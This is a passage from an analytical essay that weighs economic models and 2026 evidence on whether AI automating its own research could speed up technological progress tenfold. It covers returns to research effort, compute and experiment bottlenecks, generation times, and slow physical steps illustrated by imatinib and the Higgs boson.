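No company could pay for ten more years of such growth unless AI had already made the economy much larger or chips much cheaper. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, doubling Anthropic's computing power every year for a decade, as in the conservative scenario, would raise its annual spending to about $2 trillion. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, as in the aggressive scenario, would raise it to about $19 trillion.

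The aggressive scenario also needs algorithms to become ten million times more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn, so AI would have to become about a hundred times more efficient at learning than people. They think the limit on efficiency is well above the human brain's level, because the brain can use only algorithms that biology can implement and sees far less data in a lifetime than seems ideal for its size. That may be right, but nobody has built anything that shows it. The conservative scenario needs only a 10,000-fold improvement, which would leave AI less efficient than people.

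### The workforce one company could run

These scenarios start when AI research effort equals that of the world's human researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single company may already have enough computing power to reach that level. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

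OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A researcher's day could plausibly take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

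In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to convert tokens into work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and at that rate OpenAI's computers could match 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which reduces the total to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Comparing the chips' raw computing power with a rough estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

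These estimates all describe what the hardware could support if AI could do the work. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may well be false at first. A more capable system might be larger or need to run for longer on each step. If such a system cost a hundred times as much per day of work, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, still far more than the several thousand researchers the leading AI companies employ. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the estimate would return to 20 million in less than two years.

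The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running AI on research. In practice, that capacity serves customers, whose payments fund the chips. But capacity is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

Suppose these AI researchers joined the ten million people already working across all of science. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, adding 2 million of them would at first make progress about 15% faster, and adding 20 million would make it 2.3 times as fast. Adding 200 million would raise total effort to 21 times its present level, almost exactly what a tenfold speed-up requires. But the faster pace would last only if the workforce kept growing.

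Researcher-equivalents can be misleading when a machine does a job completely differently from people. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 300 billion hours to produce what it did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 15 years of work for every researcher in the world. AlphaFold was a major advance, but few biologists would say that it was worth as much as 15 years of all science. People would never have spent that much effort on protein shapes, because most of the 200 million weren't worth determining by experiment.

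### Do more copies mean more research?

The model already assumes that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but the returns may diminish more slowly for AI. About half of the apparent duplication in human research may really be a decline in average ability as more people become researchers, which wouldn't happen with equally able copies of an AI system. The exponent on research effort would then be about 0.875 for AI, and the conservative scenario would yield about 340 years of progress instead of 280.

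But the same formula implies that ten million times as many researchers would at first make progress 178,000 times as fast. Research effort has grown only about twentyfold since the 1930s, so no one has observed an increase large enough to confirm this. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only on growth rates of a few percent a year.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more cautious rule, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort:

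growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. Under this rule, each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate, about 2.2 percentage points if technology starts out growing at its normal 1.25% a year. The units are set so that a small increase in effort has the same effect as in the main model, so the two rules give about the same growth rate for a few extra researchers but different rates for a few million.

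Under this rule, the conservative scenario ends with progress 13 times as fast as normal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare that final speed with the tenfold speed-up they are looking for and call the case close. But progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade and averages about seven times the normal pace over the whole period, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 280.

Even that is generous, because the rule ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Including this effect at its usual strength reduces the decade's progress to about 38 years' worth in the conservative scenario and 53 in the aggressive one. The choice between these two rules therefore matters far more than uncertainty about chip sales or token prices. Historical data offer little help in choosing, because they make it hard to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder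 to find.

The economist Phil Trammell, who suggested this alternative to them, has since developed the objection in the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two identical research teams may write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

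He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and use what they learn to look for more. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but until someone builds one, extra engineers can't replace those steps.

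Trammell concludes that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at any one time. Better tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, which he calls parallelization technology, can raise the limit. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them together. If today's tools could make use of 50 million researchers, a company that ran 200 million would waste three quarters of them. By the same logic, a 2,700-fold rise in the number of researchers would produce a century of progress in a decade only if the number who can usefully work together reached the same level.

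The long-run effect depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the limit makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress can still accelerate without end, though the acceleration takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks the tools for working together have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers held progress back more than this limit did. He still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but he mainly objects that forecasters have left out this limit, which affects whether and when the explosion happens.

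AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education, and copies can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Companies are also building tools for this, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

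Copies of one system also tend to share blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein never accepted the theory's reliance on chance, and copies of him probably wouldn't have either. Today's AI copies are much more alike than people are, but developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently.

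Researchers could test much of this directly. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The experiment would cost very little compared with what AI companies spend on chips, and it would reduce the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

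### Better minds instead of more minds

The estimates so far assume that developers use all their gains to run more copies of a system that never gets cleverer. Developers can also build better systems, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think their forecast is an underestimate, because ability can matter more than numbers. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world" in a game where four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people voted on them. But voting is a poor way to combine many minds, so his win may reflect bad coordination as much as the value of genius.

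Tadepalli makes the same point about research. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, since many important ideas would never occur to any of the students, who might not recognise one if it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence, based largely on citations, that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. Citations probably exaggerate the difference, because the first person to publish a discovery gets most of the credit.

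If ability matters this much, counting copies can be wrong in either direction. Millions of mediocre AI researchers might add little, while a modest number of brilliant ones might add more than any of the scenarios allow. Tadepalli captures part of this with a model in which AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some. However many copies a company runs, people still have to do the rest. If people must do a share h of the tasks, then unlimited copies can raise research output by at most

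(1/h)^2.56

The exponent comes from his estimate of how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an infinite number of copies raises output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

Applied to research in general, this formula implies that AI would have to do more than 95% of research tasks to produce the 2,700-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade, and more than 99.8% to produce the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their scenarios when AI can do almost all of the thinking in research, but in this model the outcome depends heavily on how much it still can't do. Better systems aren't enough by themselves either, because, as Tadepalli notes, a system that can do more tasks with the same computing power has less of it for each task.

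Developers could also use their computing power to make each AI researcher think faster, which avoids much of the problem of duplicated work. If every researcher in the world thought and worked ten times as fast, they would make the same discoveries in a tenth of the time. Getting the same speed-up by adding researchers would take 21.5 times as many in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main model, and more than 160,000 times as many under the logarithmic rule. A company that could run 20 million AI researchers at human speed might do better with 2 million that think ten times as fast, at least on problems where each step depends on the one before.

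## How fast AI research could speed itself up

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort grows at a constant rate for ten years. In an intelligence explosion, that rate would rise. AI systems that do research would improve AI software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code that turn computer chips into a working system. A company could then run more of these AI researchers on the same chips, and they would improve the software again. This loop could keep accelerating progress, or it could fade as improvements get harder to find.

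### The condition for acceleration

Suppose a company has automated all of its AI research and has enough chips to run a million AI researchers. After four months, they find a way to run the same system with half the computation, so the company can now run two million. Progress is speeding up if the two million researchers halve the computation again in less than four months. If the next halving is so hard that it takes them six months, progress is slowing down even though the workforce has doubled.

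The idea production function makes this precise. Let A be the quality of AI software and S the research effort that goes into it:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that

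r = λ / β

is greater than 1. This number r is called the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress fades.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of about 0.31. If AI software had returns that low, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to keep improving than most technology.

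It also depends on better software being worth proportionally more researchers. That is straightforward if the improvement makes AI cheaper to run, because the company can run more copies. But many improvements make training more efficient, which gives the company a more capable system. Chan and colleagues assume that the extra ability is worth as much as the extra copies would have been, which they acknowledge is questionable.

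### From r to a tenfold speed-up

In the long run, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort and existing estimates of software progress for its results.

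The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields both include 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71, a range wide enough to imply very different futures.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

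The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about 16 days. All nine take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

By then, software would be several hundred times as good as when the loop began, a gain that would have taken only a little over three years at the old pace. Most of the benefit of a tenfold speed-up comes after research reaches that speed.

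The 17-month figure is sensitive to the inputs. If β stays at 1.01, the process takes 31 months with an r of 1.2 and about nine months with an r of 1.9. Many researchers think software efficiency has only tripled each year. If so, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and the whole process 29 months.

The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months.

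On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump from replacing several thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones. Even if much of that workforce were wasted, progress would probably start well above today's pace.

### Why r may be higher or lower

Computing power grew very quickly in the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. Suppose software doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, so r appears to be 1.5. If one of the three doublings happened only because companies had much bigger computers, r would be just 1 for researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

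The gains from advances in AI have almost certainly depended to some extent on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big runs but fairly small gains in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the efficiency of basic training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones.

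Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort, and they can bias estimates of r in either direction. For example, an important component of language models came from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the work behind it. If effort in the omitted fields grew more slowly than effort in language research, total effort grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher.

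Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. And they treat a smarter system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which may understate the feedback.

Even a correct value of r describes only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If that is right and the supply of chips stopped growing, AI progress would at first fall to half its usual speed. Software would have to improve twice as fast to make up for this, and a tenfold speed-up in software would make overall AI progress only five times as fast.

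### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of chips stayed the same, each could run only half as many experiments.

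Ho and Whitfill use AI companies' spending to estimate how much computing and people each contribute to research. About two thirds of research spending goes on computing and one third on people. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, these shares measure the two contributions. Doubling the researchers without adding chips would then multiply effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%.

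This correction cuts r to a third. The central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low for an explosion. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of paper counts, they got an r of about 0.96 even before the correction.

The table compares how long software would take to become 10,000 times as efficient. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, this improvement takes ten years. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β stays at 1.01.

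| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to improve 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (average of central estimates) | 3.4 months | 12 days | 18 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 5 years |
| 0.46 (same average, corrected for computing) | 6.6 months | 11 years | 120 years |

The bottom row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because companies will keep buying chips. But it shows how much depends on whether researchers can learn more from the chips they already have.

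Better software might allow more experiments on the same chips by reducing the computation each one needs. If a useful experiment means training a small model to a given level of performance, doubling the efficiency of training lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses at least a thousandth as much computation as the largest training run, a company with a fixed supply of chips could run no more experiments than before, however good its software became.

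In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computing as relative prices changed. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

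AI research could also speed up a lot before a shortage of computing power stopped the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which thinking can partly replace experiments. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, which leaves room for a tenfold speed-up. Without more experiments, however, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

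Ho and Whitfill think researchers would learn more from experiments than from further modelling. For example, a company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. Researchers could also check how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although testing this at the largest scale would be very expensive.

### Loops through chips and the economy

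AI could also help design better chips, which would relieve the shortage. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, describes how abundant AI could speed up other technologies and the production of goods. Their full model, revised in July 2026, treats research as a network in which progress in one technology helps the others.

Two feedback loops can together make AI progress accelerate even if each would slow down on its own. Suppose r, the number of times quality doubles when research effort doubles, is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, and that doubling the quality of either doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of research effort then leads to another 0.6 doublings through better software and 0.5 through better chips. Because the total, 1.1, is more than one, progress accelerates.

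According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest. Chips also take years to manufacture and install, so the loop that includes hardware runs much more slowly than the software loop.

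Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better AI system earns its developer more money, which the developer can spend on more chips and data to build the next one. A single company's revenue is enough to drive this loop, even if the whole economy doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

No company has automated all of its AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

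One analysis measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The analysis puts the return on research effort at 1, meaning that doubling the effort doubles software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop of AI speeding up AI research then sustains itself if 4.5 points of extra ability are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort for each point.

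One estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Doubling the efficiency of software would therefore raise research effort by about half, which is less than the doubling the loop requires.

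The fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers more productive doesn't give them more chips for experiments. This suggests the loop was some way below the threshold when the estimate was made in mid-2026.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit has probably been rising. If the first ten points had raised productivity to 1.5 times its starting level and the last six had raised it to four times that level, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold.

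The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but some of these leave little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Progress on such tasks could speed up AI research for a while, until the remaining work depends on something AI is bad at. It could also make AI far better at improving AI but only slightly better at biology or history, which would add little to total intellectual progress.

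In a short note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list these and other reasons why an acceleration might fizzle. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How long each round takes

If doubling times kept shrinking as they do in Chan and colleagues' sequence, software would become infinitely good after 19 months, which nobody expects. Ord argues that the usual formula makes such growth look much easier to achieve than it is, because it treats improvement as continuous. But AI researchers have to build a better system before it can help build the next one. The time it takes to build each system is called the generation time.

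Ord illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

An infinite number of rounds would fit into four years, and computers would become infinitely fast at the end of them.

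Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two things are true. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to more than any limit. Writing Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings, the conditions are

ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

Generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the rounds took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would have no limit. Only about 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years, so AI's ability would still be finite by then even if each round multiplied it by a million. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years, and ability would become infinite even if each round added only the same small amount.

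In practice, generation time surely can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that some kinds of improvement have much longer cycles than others. Engineers might change the software around a model in seconds, redesign its main training in months and replace a chipmaking technology in decades. The quickest changes affect only a small part of the system, so they probably run out unless the slower parts improve too.

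Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months. The rounds would last 24, 12 and 6 months, and then 3 months each. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and a year later they would be 512 times as fast. Growth would still be extraordinary, but it would be exponential, with speed doubling every three months.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Growth starts at the pace set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens each round of research. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

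A tenfold speed-up looks much more demanding when Chan and colleagues' calculation includes a minimum time for each generation of AI. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every generation took three months, software would have to become about 100 times as good in each one to improve ten times as fast as today. If every generation took one month, software would have to become nearly five times as good each month. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but it isn't clear how much time either approach can save.

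The difference between infinite and very fast growth matters less than it seems for how much intellectual progress is possible. With r at 1.39, a 10,000-fold improvement in software takes about 18 months if nothing limits the pace. It would take about 22 months if software could double at most once a month, and about three and a half years if it could double at most once every three months. All of these are far shorter than the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. Whether r stays above 1 for that long is much more uncertain.

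Ord also warns that nobody can tell from a short stretch of data whether growth is on course to become infinite. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, it would be accelerating, but continuing the pattern would never produce an infinite value. If automation simply made everything ten times as fast, a company could do a decade's worth of ordinary AI research each year without an explosion.

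### What changed in 2026

AI systems now do a large share of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. An entry in METR's *Notes* argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

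Anthropic has also estimated the share of research that Claude leads while people supervise only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but only a very large error could account for the whole increase.

AI can do well at open-ended research if it has a clear way to measure success. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways to use a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer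 cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. The models did worse when the researcher had chosen well. In 127 such cases, Claude rated their suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

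Results also depend on how much room for improvement earlier researchers have left. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

METR tried something similar with code that people had already spent nearly two years improving. Volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 each, the best two AI models sped up the training by only about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain, so $10,000 spent on human work would have bought about 4%.

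This test is probably more informative than Anthropic's about research at a leading AI company, where the easy improvements are also gone. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the best existing methods. But the test dates from July, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since.

### Has progress already accelerated?

METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in a November 2026 report that Anthropic's AI has been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating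 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the findings in detail.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop is working. It is weaker evidence that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding chips quickly in the same months. Even if AI makes research twice as fast while computing power is growing, r could still be below 1.

When AI progress speeds up, it is hard to identify the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That earlier acceleration looks more like the effect of one new method than of AI improving itself.

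*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, shows a more recent fall in the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict the next token of text they haven't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8, equivalent to fewer than about 2.2 tokens.

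Nearly all of the recent improvement came in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The loss then fell from roughly 0.9 to below 0.8 in less than a year, a larger drop than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

This contrast exaggerates the change in AI progress as a whole. The measure leaves out reasoning and other training done after pretraining, which gave OpenAI most of its gains in the years when the loss barely changed. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI credits the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

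Some sceptics think that tests and forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. This is a fair reason not to extrapolate from tests, because real work is messier than a test with a definite answer. But it doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because AI could double the speed of research without doing very long tasks alone.

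In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, raised the more fundamental objection that AI research is too messy for automated trial and error. Researchers spend much of their time looking through data, developing intuitions and making expensive bets based on a feeling. In one project, his team found that a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, which he called a lucky find. He expected AI to make research easier and faster, but not to set off an explosion of progress, because progress depended too much on growing computing power.

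Events in 2026 have weakened part of this case. Lambert doubted there would be an obvious acceleration and pointed out that AI had made no discoveries despite having read nearly everything, but it has since made many. His point about computing power still stands, since no company has tried to keep up its progress without buying more chips.

Lambert also suggested a test of his view. If extra computing power for research really set off rapid progress, AI companies would move chips from serving customers to research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used by its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so the company clearly finds them useful. But this growth happened within OpenAI's research computing, so it doesn't show whether research is taking a larger share of all the company's chips.

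## Experiments, equipment and other steps that thinking cannot hurry

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so AI systems can set them up, run them and read the results themselves. In most other sciences, someone has to grow cells, build a machine or follow patients for years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

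### A drug and a particle

In 1960, two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally short chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Thirty years later, biologists showed that a faulty protein that this abnormality produces was enough to cause the disease in mice. By then, chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy were looking for a molecule to block the protein, and they found imatinib.

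The first patient took imatinib in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received a high enough dose, and American regulators approved the drug in May 2001.

| Step | When | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of the disease | 1960–1990 | A good deal, but biologists also needed new tools for reading and altering genes |
| Find a molecule that blocks the protein | Late 1980s to early 1990s | Most of it |
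| Test it on cells and animals, and turn it into a pill | 1993–1998 | The planning and the company's decisions, but not the time animals take to react |
| Test it on patients | 1998–2001 | Very little |
| Review the results | About ten weeks in 2001 | Most of it |
| Find out how many patients survive ten years | 2000–2017 | Only the delay after the ten years were over |

Watching how cells, animals and patients reacted took perhaps four of the eight years between the first tests of imatinib on cells and its approval. Its development was unusually quick because the drug worked so well that a few dozen patients were enough to show it.

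Physicists predicted the Higgs boson 48 years before they found it. In 1964, several physicists proposed that a field filling all of space gives some particles their mass, and Peter Higgs pointed out that such a field should have a particle of its own. In 1984, physicists began planning the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that could find this particle. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the project in 1994 and switched the machine on in 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection damaged some of its magnets and delayed the work by more than a year. CERN announced the particle's discovery in July 2012.

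Better thinking might have avoided the faulty connection and shortened the design work, but people would still have had to dig a 27-kilometre tunnel and produce the collisions. Physicists measure the strength of a signal in standard deviations, and that number grows with the square root of the number of collisions. In December 2011, the signal was roughly three standard deviations, and physicists require five to claim a discovery. Getting from three to five takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many collisions.

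Better analysis can replace some experiments. Radovic, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics*, estimated that machine learning helped one of the Higgs searches as much as collecting about 50% more data would have. That saving is useful but far from tenfold, and it still requires a working collider. Physicists already have plenty of theories about what lies beyond the Higgs boson, but they lack the data to choose between them. This shortage could slow "the discovery of all of physics", which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted AI will bring, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026).

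### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose a project takes ten years, and one of those years is waiting that nobody can shorten. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the other nine years shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 1.9 years, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does everything else a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 years. Even if everything else takes no time, the project still takes a year, so it can never go more than ten times as fast.

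In general, if u is the share of the time that can't be shortened and AI makes the rest k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

If a fraction u of a project's time can't be shortened, the whole project can't go more than 1/u times faster, however much the rest is sped up. For example, if half of the eight years spent developing imatinib couldn't have been shortened, unlimited intelligence would at most have doubled the speed of its development.

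This limit applies to a single project, or to a chain of projects in which each one needs the results of the last, but not to the number of projects that can run at the same time. If AI found 50 promising molecules in the time people took to find one, and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would have 50 new drugs after four years. Each drug would be developed only twice as fast, but medicine would progress far more than twice as fast. A slow step therefore slows progress most when discoveries have to come one after another, or when there aren't enough laboratories and patients to run projects in parallel.

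A tenfold limit on the speedup would also allow a great deal of progress over a century. At its ordinary growth rate, DeLong's index of useful ideas would take about 230 years after 2027 to match the proportional growth of all recorded history. At ten times that rate, it would take about 23 years.

### Why Amodei expects tenfold progress in biology

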